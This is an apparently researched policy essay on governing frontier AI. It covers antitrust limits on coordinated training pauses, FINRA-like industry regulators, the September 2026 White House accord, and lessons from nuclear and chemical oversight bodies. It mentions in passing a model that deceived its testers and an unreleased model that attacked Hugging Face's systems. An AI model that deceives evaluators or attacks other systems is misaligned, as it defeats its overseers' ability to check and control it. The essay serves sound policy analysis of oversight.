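An agreement to slow development looks like a limit on output. Suppose two developers agree to delay their new models from March to June. Customers use older models for three more months, and neither developer loses customers to the other by waiting. Two steelmakers that agree to run their furnaces at half capacity protect themselves from competition in much the same way. Felstead also counts agreements to limit product development as output restrictions, so stopping at the training stage does not avoid the problem.

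A court might not apply the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court called limits on output a paradigm of what the Sherman Act forbids. Yet it declined to condemn the NCAA's rules automatically, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. Courts may also hesitate to apply the rule to a kind of arrangement they have little experience with. Developers could make both arguments, but the comparison with a sports league is weak because companies can build and sell AI models without agreeing to slow down.

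Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to pause does not break it, even if its rivals then choose to do the same. Alaga and Schuett's voluntary pausing therefore carries little risk, while their pausing agreement carries the most. Felstead considers the mutual auditor easier to defend, because the developers make no contract with each other and an independent party applies the tests, but one company's failure on those tests would still stop another company's work. The commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that would make a pause reliable are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement.

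The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the Sherman Act, and the Department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each lost five dollars, they could recover $150 million for their $50 million in losses, and could collect all of it from any one company in the agreement.

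### Safety as a defence

Developers who agreed to slow down would say they did so to protect the public. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price before a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger lives. The court did not consider whether this was true. It called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

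Safety can still matter under the ruling, because competitors may defend an agreement by showing that it improves competition. A shared test might do so if it gave customers reliable information about which model is safer, since developers could then compete on safety. But competitors cannot argue that the public would be safer if they competed less, which is the main argument for a pacing agreement.

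Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with frontier AI. Clients at least choose their engineers, whereas the victims of an AI catastrophe may never have bought anything from the developer, and competition for customers does little to protect people who are not customers. That seems a real difference. But the engineers' bridges could also fall on strangers, and that risk did not persuade the court, so a company's lawyers would be unwise to rely on the difference.

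### Partial shelter, waivers and new law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects some joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC in advance are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. Developers that contract to design tests together would probably qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, and most limits on a member's other research, so it would not cover a training pause. Felstead suggests amending the Act to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, provided that the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

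A developer can ask the Department for a business review letter, which sets out whether the Department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Either can take months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, and a favourable answer does not prevent customers or state attorneys general from suing. Companies also have less general guidance than they used to. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). They have since asked for public comments on new ones.

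In September, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". If the waiver were only a promise by federal agencies not to sue, it would have the same weakness as a business review letter. A stronger waiver may already exist in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 for pandemic medical supplies. Its usual purpose is to help industry produce more, so using it to slow an industry down would be new.

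Congress could remove the antitrust risk by requiring pauses, because companies that pause to comply with a statute are not conspiring. Alaga and Schuett's pausing requirements avoid the risk for this reason. Congress could instead leave pausing voluntary and protect companies that agree to it. Two senators and two representatives, from both parties, proposed this on 23 July in the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Their bill covers six kinds of risk, including AI that helps make biological weapons and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. It would protect companies that share information about these risks or coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI.

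Under the bill, developers would have to notify the Department of Justice before a coordinated delay, but they would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. A court could still stop a delay that was reasonably likely to make the risk worse. The Just Security article, written by supporters of the bill who advised its sponsors, says these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. Developers might find it hard to prove that addressing the risk was their only purpose, since each benefits commercially when its rivals wait.

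### The European test

A US exemption would not protect developers from EU competition law, which applies to agreements that affect the EU market, wherever the companies are based. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit or control "technical development". A pacing agreement would fit that description very well.

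Unlike the Sherman Act, the treaty contains a written exception. Under Article 101(3), companies may keep a restrictive agreement if they prove that it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
- The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

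Developers could argue that safer models are a form of technical progress and that users share the benefit. They would have more trouble showing that a pause is indispensable, because a regulator might reply that stricter testing or a shorter delay would be enough. If every frontier developer joined, they would also have to show that enough competition remained, perhaps by arguing that they still competed on the price and quality of existing models.

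The European Commission has allowed manufacturers to agree to drop their worst products, but has fined others for agreeing to hold back better ones. In its CECED decision of 1999, it let washing-machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models. Buyers saved on electricity, society gained from lower pollution, and the makers still competed on price and other features. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. A common minimum standard for releasing AI models resembles the washing-machine agreement, while a general slowdown looks more like the diesel one, even though its purpose is safety.

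### The lawsuit of September 2026

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, to slow AI development, and that the agreement would make subscriptions less valuable. They trace the agreement to the July petition, in which employees of several developers acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

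The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down for safety on its own, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object only to the companies deciding together to slow down. These concessions make the complaint more reasonable but also narrower, because much of what the executives did in public was ask for government action.

An agreement may be difficult to prove. The executives endorsed a general idea but did not say publicly who would slow down, by how much or for how long. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to state facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not merely similar behaviour by competitors. The subscribers can cite *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which the court inferred a conspiracy from an open invitation to several film distributors who then acted on it. Their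 case would be much stronger if they found evidence of private discussions about a common pace.

The plaintiffs also need to show harm. When they sued, no joint slowdown had visibly affected a subscription. OpenAI has since paused training and Anthropic has delayed it, so the plaintiffs can now cite actual delays. But each company attributes its delay to its own safety needs, and the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down for such reasons.

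As of December 2026, the public record of the case contains only the complaint and reactions to it, with no ruling on whether the claims can go ahead.

### Can safety work begin without an exemption?

In September, Altman replied to Amodei that developers did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin giving each other confidence about safety. Amodei wanted the government to at least permit the conversations before they began.

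Some evidence supports OpenAI's position. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. A developer can also host embedded evaluators, publish its results and pause its own training without making an agreement with a competitor. Felstead himself thinks most safety collaboration would probably survive a lawsuit.

Still, fear of a lawsuit can prevent cooperation that a court would have allowed. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect foreign companies copying their models, and had not discussed how to counter it. Companies have an interest in blaming the law for their failure to cooperate, and the Just Security article acknowledges that rivalry is also a cause. But the members wanted to stop the copying for commercial reasons,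 so their caution is fairly good evidence that the fear is real.

Altman's view is persuasive for testing and transparency but not for a joint slowdown. In November, he and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had hurt it competitively. Evaluators who publish their findings could tell OpenAI what its rivals are doing, but could not assure it that they will also wait next time. For that assurance, OpenAI would need either a promise from them, which is legally risky under the Sherman Act, or a law that binds all of them.

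Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption from competition law, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. His concern justifies strict conditions on an exemption, but refusing one entirely would not help a developer that has good reason to slow down and would lose too much by doing so alone.

### Ranking the clauses of a sample agreement

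Suppose four frontier developers sign an agreement with five clauses. They will run shared tests for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents to each other, and release no model that fails a common standard. If any member's model fails the most serious test, all four will stop training for 60 days. A member that breaks the rules can be expelled. The table ranks the clauses from the most to the least risky under US law.

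| Rank | Clause | Likely treatment | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60-day training pause | Possibly illegal per se | Have a statute require it, or let each company decide for itself |
| 2 | Common release standard | Rule of reason, unless it works as an agreed delay | Have independent experts set it, and fix no release dates |
| 3 | Expulsion | Depends on what the expelled member loses | Give reasons and an appeal, and keep the tests open to non-members |
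| 4 | Incident reports | Usually rule of reason | Leave out prices, release dates and training plans |
| 5 | Shared tests | Rule of reason, with protection under the 1993 Act | Notify the agencies, and attach no automatic pause |

The training pause comes first because the developers promise each other to produce less for a time, and three of them would stop even though their own models had passed the test. The failed test gives them a better reason to pause than a fixed schedule would, but under *Professional Engineers* the court may refuse to consider that reason.

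The release standard also keeps some products off the market. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court recognised that any product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make certain products. It also recognised that safety standards can benefit customers if they rest on expert judgement and the procedure keeps out commercial bias. Four companies writing a standard that only their own models can meet would have trouble showing either.

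Expulsion would be fairly harmless if the member lost only a seat at meetings. It would be serious if customers or governments required membership, since three companies could then push a competitor out of the market. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). It declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a shop as automatically illegal without evidence that the cooperative controlled something the shop needed to compete.

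Incident reports can help every developer fix a fault, but a report that reveals when one company will be ready to release a model could also help its rivals time their own releases. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects the exchange of information about cyber threats. This would cover some AI incidents, but it might not cover a report about a model that deceived its testers. Shared tests are the safest clause in an agreement because each company can use the results to improve its own model and continue to compete.

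This ranking treats each clause separately, but a plaintiff would read them together. If failing a shared test triggers the pause, and any developer that ignores the pause is expelled, the tests and the expulsion clause become part of the agreement to limit output. The developers would do better to put the tests and incident reports in a separate contract that doesn't depend on a pause, and not to agree to a pause until Congress protects or requires one. Under that contract, each company would learn when a rival's model had failed, but would still have to decide alone whether to stop.

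## An industry body with power over its members

Developers that agree to stop training may break competition law, and any of them can withdraw from the agreement. A statute could address both problems by requiring developers to join a common body and obey its rules. US brokers have worked under a similar arrangement since the late 1930s. Their self-regulatory organisation (SRO), now called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), answers to a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most American proposals in 2026 for an AI industry body are modelled on FINRA.

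### How FINRA makes brokers obey

Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a US federal law, a brokerage firm that trades securities for the public generally has to belong to a registered association of dealers, which in practice means FINRA. A firm needs FINRA's approval before it opens and again before it substantially changes its business.

FINRA drafts the rules, but most take effect only after the SEC invites public comment and approves them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative, although it rarely does (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and the public governors cannot have material business ties to a member.

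FINRA's investigators can demand documents and sworn testimony from any member and its staff. They don't need a court order, because a person who refuses to cooperate can lose the right to work in the industry. Many cases settle. A hearing panel decides the rest and may fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal appeals court. Under FINRA's rules, an appeal to the SEC puts a fine on hold but not an expulsion.

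FINRA has limited power to collect its fines. It had expelled a firm called Fiero Brothers, barred its owner and fined them $1 million, but in *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011) a federal appeals court held that FINRA had no authority to sue for the money. Brokers who want to stay in business pay their fines because FINRA can otherwise exclude them, but those who have already left can often avoid paying. FINRA's power therefore depends on the threat of exclusion, which is effective only because the law bars non-member firms from the market.

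### What an AI body would need to block a release

FINRA mostly punishes past misconduct. It does not test a company's shares before the public can buy them or judge whether they are a good investment. But two of its powers resemble a block on release. In many public offerings, brokers may not start selling until FINRA says it does not object to what the underwriters will earn. FINRA can also ask a hearing panel for a temporary order that stops a firm from harming investors while a case continues. An AI body would need something like the first power for new models and the second for models already in use.

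Compulsory membership alone would not support either power. A statute would also have to ban releasing a frontier model without the body's approval. Otherwise, a company that expected to fail could refuse to submit its model and pay a fine. Thomas would extend the ban to distributors, so cloud providers and resellers could not offer a foreign model until the SRO had certified the US version. Developers of open-weights models have little reason to cooperate, so he would make the companies that deploy those models responsible for compliance, and the supervisor would keep a register of models that had passed. He concedes that a determined individual could still get around these controls.

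The body would also need access to a model before its developer decides to release it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies now grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. They want companies to commit to funding and access together for several years, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. The access would cover models used only inside the company. This might have helped in July, when a model OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

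The body also needs a standard that a model can fail. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the science of testing frontier models is too immature for firm verdicts. Tests become outdated as models improve, and a certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next. They would instead certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring. That is sensible for a general seal of quality, but it makes blocking a particular model harder. A developer could follow every approved process and still produce a model that attacks other people's computers, so the body would need at least a few results that count as failure regardless of the process followed.

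Finally, someone must have the authority to issue the order. Thomas considers enforcement the least developed part of the AI proposals, because they do not explain who checks compliance or what happens when a developer disputes a finding. In his own design, models would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, even if only the developer's staff would use them. The SRO would examine developers and impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests, while the public supervisor would focus on major violations that call for large fines or suspending a released model.

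Expulsion, FINRA's strongest sanction, suits AI less well. If only members could sell frontier models, expelling a developer over one dangerous model would take all its products away from customers. A body would hesitate to do that to a company on which thousands of businesses depend, and the company would know it. An order against a single model is easier to justify and therefore a more believable threat. Expulsion also would not stop the developer from using the model internally, so the statute would have to let the body or its supervisor forbid that separately.

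### What the 2026 proposals would give the body

On 25 June, Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Hassabis followed with a personal essay on 14 July, and three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. By then, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed on bodies that could limit access to models deemed too dangerous, but the written proposals are much less definite about that power.

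Hassabis proposes a review of up to 30 days before release in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this proposal to Google, but Google's paper sets no testing period. Under Google's plan, a developer would publish its own safety framework, hire auditors to check each year that it had followed the framework and, before a major release, attest to the FARO that it had done so. The auditors' reports would be confidential, and the company could respond to their findings before they became final. Tests of the models might become compulsory later. The FARO would "enforce" safety measures, but the paper does not say that the body could refuse a release, and Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the audits as voluntary.

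Hassabis goes further by proposing that passing the review eventually become a condition of deployment in the US. He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the situation were serious enough, but he does not explain how it would order one. Because the review would govern deployment, a developer could presumably keep training a model that had failed and using it internally.

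Both proposals would have the body regulate companies that build frontier models, but they define frontier models differently. Google would begin with models trained using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic calculations) and later replace that figure with a test of what a model can do. Hassabis would start with capability benchmarks, which the body itself would set and update. Thomas would have the public supervisor set the threshold, because member companies have an interest in setting it in their own favor. This seems the safest arrangement, since the threshold determines which companies pay for compliance and which vote on the rules.

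Everyone expects the industry to provide most of the money. Thomas estimates that good engineers cost around $1 million a year, and large-scale tests also need a lot of compute. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the companies whose debt they rated, which lost the agencies public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let industry pay for shared testing tools, but not for the people who decide what counts as safe. Thomas prefers a levy on companies that sell compute, so that no developer controls much of the budget. The levy would reduce the influence of OpenAI and Anthropic more than that of Google, which both sells compute and develops models.

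Proposals also differ on which agency should supervise the body. The SEC, which the Bessent plan reportedly names, knows how to oversee SROs but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a biological attack. Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. Thomas would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing unit in the Commerce Department, while admitting that Commerce tends to favour industry.

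| Proposal | Members | Funding | Supervisor | Testing before release | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO (June) | Developers of frontier models | Industry | Commerce, Treasury or Energy suggested | No period set; the developer attests | None stated |
| Hassabis's Standards Body (July) | Developers whose models meet its benchmarks | Mostly industry | Federal, agency not named | Up to 30 days, at first voluntary | Yes, in the US market, once tests are compulsory |
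| Bessent plan (reported in July) | Not reported | Not reported | SEC | Not reported | Not reported |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (reported in September) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders | Not reported | None | Would set standards; no period reported | None reported |

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be operating before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The federal version had stalled by September, when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's tentative name and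 the decision to operate without government oversight come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

The authority would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) found that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. The founders could give it contractual power over their own models, but a promise to withhold a model on the authority's orders would raise the competition problem again. The authority could more safely publish a finding that a model had failed and let the developer decide whether to release it.

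The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of December 2026, there is no reliable report that they have done so or published a charter. According to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026), Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, told a conference in Dublin in October that some sort of international standards body would eventually be needed. His remark suggests that he did not expect to launch one soon.

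### The White House text of September 2026

The administration obtained a voluntary promise in place of a regulator. Executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the document, which appeared in news reports under two names. President Trump posted it on 29 September as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the text is titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* shows.

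Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess it, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", so each company still decides whether to stop its own models.

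An auditor can therefore only report a dangerous model to the board committee. The committee might persuade the company to stop, which could be valuable if the committee is truly independent, but a company's board could always do that. Reuters reported that, after the 3 December meeting, the White House said the committees would aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Each company's own board will therefore judge whether the company has kept its commitments.

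The promise may still have some legal effect. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that breaks it, presumably for deceiving customers. He also observes that the text does not address when the government may intervene. A deception case would be far too slow to stop a model that was attacking other systems, and it would concern what the company had told the public rather than how dangerous the model was.

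The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* argues that this could be the most important part if it works as the antitrust waiver that Amodei had requested. Even then, customers and state attorneys general could sue. The document also acknowledges that turning the commitments into law over time may make sense.

### The constitutional objections

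If Congress did create an AI body with FINRA's powers, a developer whose release it blocked would probably challenge the body's constitutionality. One objection is that Congress cannot give governmental power to private parties. The Supreme Court relied on this principle in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) to strike down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners fix working hours for the rest of the industry, troubled that a business could have to obey its competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme because the producers only proposed prices and a public commission set them. Under this private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help regulate if it remains subordinate to a public agency.

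The court applied the same principle in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects charges from telephone companies to subsidise services for schools, libraries, and rural and poor households, and a private company estimates how much money the fund will need. The court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and the company only made recommendations, which the FCC could accept or reject. The ruling supports an AI body that tests models and advises an agency. It gives less support to one that stops a model on its own authority, because the company gave nobody orders.

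*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerned a sanction much closer to a halt. In 2023, FINRA accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of disobeying an order to stop certain practices and sought to expel it through a fast-track procedure. Alpine sued. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would take effect at once and might put the firm out of business before any public official had looked at the case. The court therefore barred FINRA from enforcing an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it or the time for seeking review had run out.

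The ruling was preliminary and deliberately narrow. The court did not find FINRA unconstitutional, and it let the disciplinary proceeding continue. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, would have stopped the proceeding altogether. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

Whether the comparison holds for an AI body depends on what the order does to the developer. A large company can survive a 30-day delay to one model, so a court might accept public review afterwards. For a small developer with a single product, the same delay could be as final as expulsion was for Alpine. It is safer for the body to recommend a halt and the public supervisor to order it, with an official on call who can decide within hours. Thomas's proposal partly follows this approach by letting the supervisor enforce the rules directly against members. It would also require the supervisor's approval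 for every new rule.

Alpine's other objection was to how FINRA's hearing officers are appointed. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint "Officers of the United States". In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's in-house judges were such officers. Alpine argued that FINRA's hearing officers do similar work, yet a private company appoints them. The appeals court did not decide the point, because Alpine had not shown that the appointments alone would cause it irreparable harm.

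FINRA's defenders reply that its staff are not officers because FINRA is not part of the government. It grew out of an industry association, and no official appoints its board. The SEC approves its rules and can review its sanctions afresh, and federal appeals courts have accepted similar arrangements for decades. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), contrasting the securities industry's private self-regulators with the board that oversees company auditors, which the government had created and whose members it appointed.

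This defence would be harder to use for an AI body that Congress created from scratch. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it by special law for public purposes and the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Thomas wants an AI board that the president cannot remove, because he reads *Trump v. Slaughter* as letting the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He suggests that the statute could name the first directors or set up a committee to select them. Under *Lebron*, a one-time choice would probably be less risky than a permanent power of appointment. However, the features that keep the board independent of the president also make it harder to defend as a private body under public control.

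### Evidence from nuclear power and chemicals

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants, rates them and reports the results privately to the companies that run them. It cannot fine a company or close a reactor, but Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), shows how it gained influence anyway. Chief executives heard one another's ratings at private meetings, and none wanted the lowest. The industry's mutual insurer also took INPO membership and ratings into account. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reinforced both pressures because it could close a plant.

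Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised its management for years without much result. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had much more influence after the shutdown. Early in 1988, its president, Zack Pate, sent the company a scathing assessment of its senior management, and the company's president and chairman both soon left. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989. INPO understood the problem earlier and in more detail than the public did, but the company made the necessary changes only after the NRC had shut the plant down.

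INPO also had an advantage that an AI body would lack. Nuclear utilities at the time mostly served separate territories and did not compete for customers, so they could share their failures fairly freely. They also knew that another serious accident might turn the public against every reactor. AI developers share some of that fear, but a company whose model is delayed can lose customers to rivals within weeks.

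Responsible Care, a programme of the US chemical industry, is closer to a consortium without a supervisor. The industry's main trade association adopted it after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to accept codes of practice on safety and pollution, but in the early years the association did not punish those that ignored them.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used official records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering more than 3,000 facilities and more than 1,000 companies, and weighted the emissions by toxicity. They estimated what a facility of a given size and industry would normally emit, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved relative to that benchmark. Companies that polluted more were more likely to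 join. After the programme started, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some estimates they improved more slowly.

The study cannot prove that membership made companies worse, because companies chose whether to join and may have differed in ways the data did not capture. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They compared similar plants over a longer period and estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16%. One plausible explanation is that a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying to meet its standards.

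Emissions are routine and easy to count, whereas a frontier model might cause one disaster after years without a serious accident. Members of an AI body could therefore neglect their standards for a long time before anyone noticed. As reported, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start much as Responsible Care did, with published standards and no known penalty for breaking them. Insurers and large customers could give it some of INPO's influence by refusing to deal with developers that lacked its certificate, but at Peach Bottom a public regulator still had to shut the plant.

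## What existing international bodies can order

The regulator that shut Peach Bottom had authority only inside the United States. States have set up a few bodies above the national level that can make demands of unwilling governments or companies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can demand inspections. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and the European Commission can take an AI model off the European market.

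### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA gets its power over a country from several agreements. The IAEA Statute lets the agency apply safeguards when a state asks for them. Safeguards are checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Each of these states signs an agreement with the agency that sets out what inspectors may see. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises open only the sites they choose to inspectors. The states with the leading AI developers would probably want a similar exception from any AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

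Most International Atomic Energy Agency inspections are routine visits to sites a state has declared. If the state's information is inadequate, the agency may request a special inspection, which can include places the state never declared. The agency cannot order a country to close a reactor or stop enriching uranium, so a special inspection is about the strongest demand it can make.

The 35-member Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and no member has a veto. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it must call on the state to correct the breach, and it must report the breach to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It can also suspend the agency's assistance to that state.

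### North Korea's refusal in 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In May, the country declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. By July, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inspectors had found from their samples that the declared plutonium and waste could not have come from the same operation. In a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), the agency's director general, Hans Blix, compared the two to "two gloves which don't match". There had to be more plutonium, but the analysis could not show whether it was grams or kilograms.

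The inspectors looked for the missing waste because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Information from a third party pointed to two likely stores at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. Satellite pictures showed that one was being covered with earth and planted with trees. At the other, two agency officials had seen only a one-storey building in September, but pictures taken during its construction showed another storey underneath.

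The agency spent months asking for an informal visit, which it thought North Korea would find easier to accept. North Korea replied that the sites were military and that the agency should not have used a third party's information. On 9 February 1993, the agency formally requested a special inspection, the first time it had done so for an undeclared site.

Article 77 of the safeguards agreement let the agency enter additional places only "in agreement with" North Korea, and a separate procedure would settle any dispute. In urgent cases, though, Article 18 let the Board call on North Korea to act without waiting for that procedure. The Board did so on 25 February, without a vote, and asked Blix to report back within a month.

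North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. Blix answered that the safeguards agreement would remain in force until the withdrawal took effect, three months after notice. He was probably legally right, but on 16 March North Korea replied that it could not receive the inspectors. On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in breach, said that the agency could not verify whether material had gone into weapons, and referred the case to the Security Council.

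The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 825 (1993)* on 11 May by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to comply and urged other states to encourage it to do so, but imposed no penalty. Three months after the formal request, the inspectors still had not seen either site.

According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993 but allowed only limited inspections. In May 1994, it hurriedly removed the fuel from its reactor, which left inspectors unable to work out the reactor's history. The Board then cut off all technical assistance except medical aid, and North Korea left the agency three days later. It froze its main nuclear facilities only after negotiating a deal with the United States, which offered to arrange new power reactors in return. Agency inspectors monitored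 the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The agency quickly detected the false declaration and could establish publicly that North Korea had broken its agreement. But it could not enter a building without permission, preserve the evidence in the reactor or penalise North Korea beyond withdrawing its own help. An AI agency with the same powers could ask to test a model, declare any refusal a breach and pass the case on. That might work against a slow build-up of computing capacity, but it could be too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which was over within days.

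Referral can take much longer than it did in 1993. The IAEA Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but needed a second resolution to report it to the Security Council. It passed that resolution in September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). By then, Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran was keeping inspectors out of them. The Council had met to discuss the referral by 27 October, according to PressTV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026).

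### The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans chemical weapons. Its members have agreed in advance to let inspectors in at short notice. The Convention binds states, which must pass national laws to apply it to companies and individuals. OPCW inspectors routinely visit private chemical plants because many civilian chemicals could also be used in weapons. The organisation therefore has more experience with commercial secrets than most international bodies.

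Under Article IX of the Convention, any member state may request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory or under its control. The requesting state must explain what raised its suspicion and send the request to the Director-General and the Executive Council of 41 member states. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing the inspection. The suspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.

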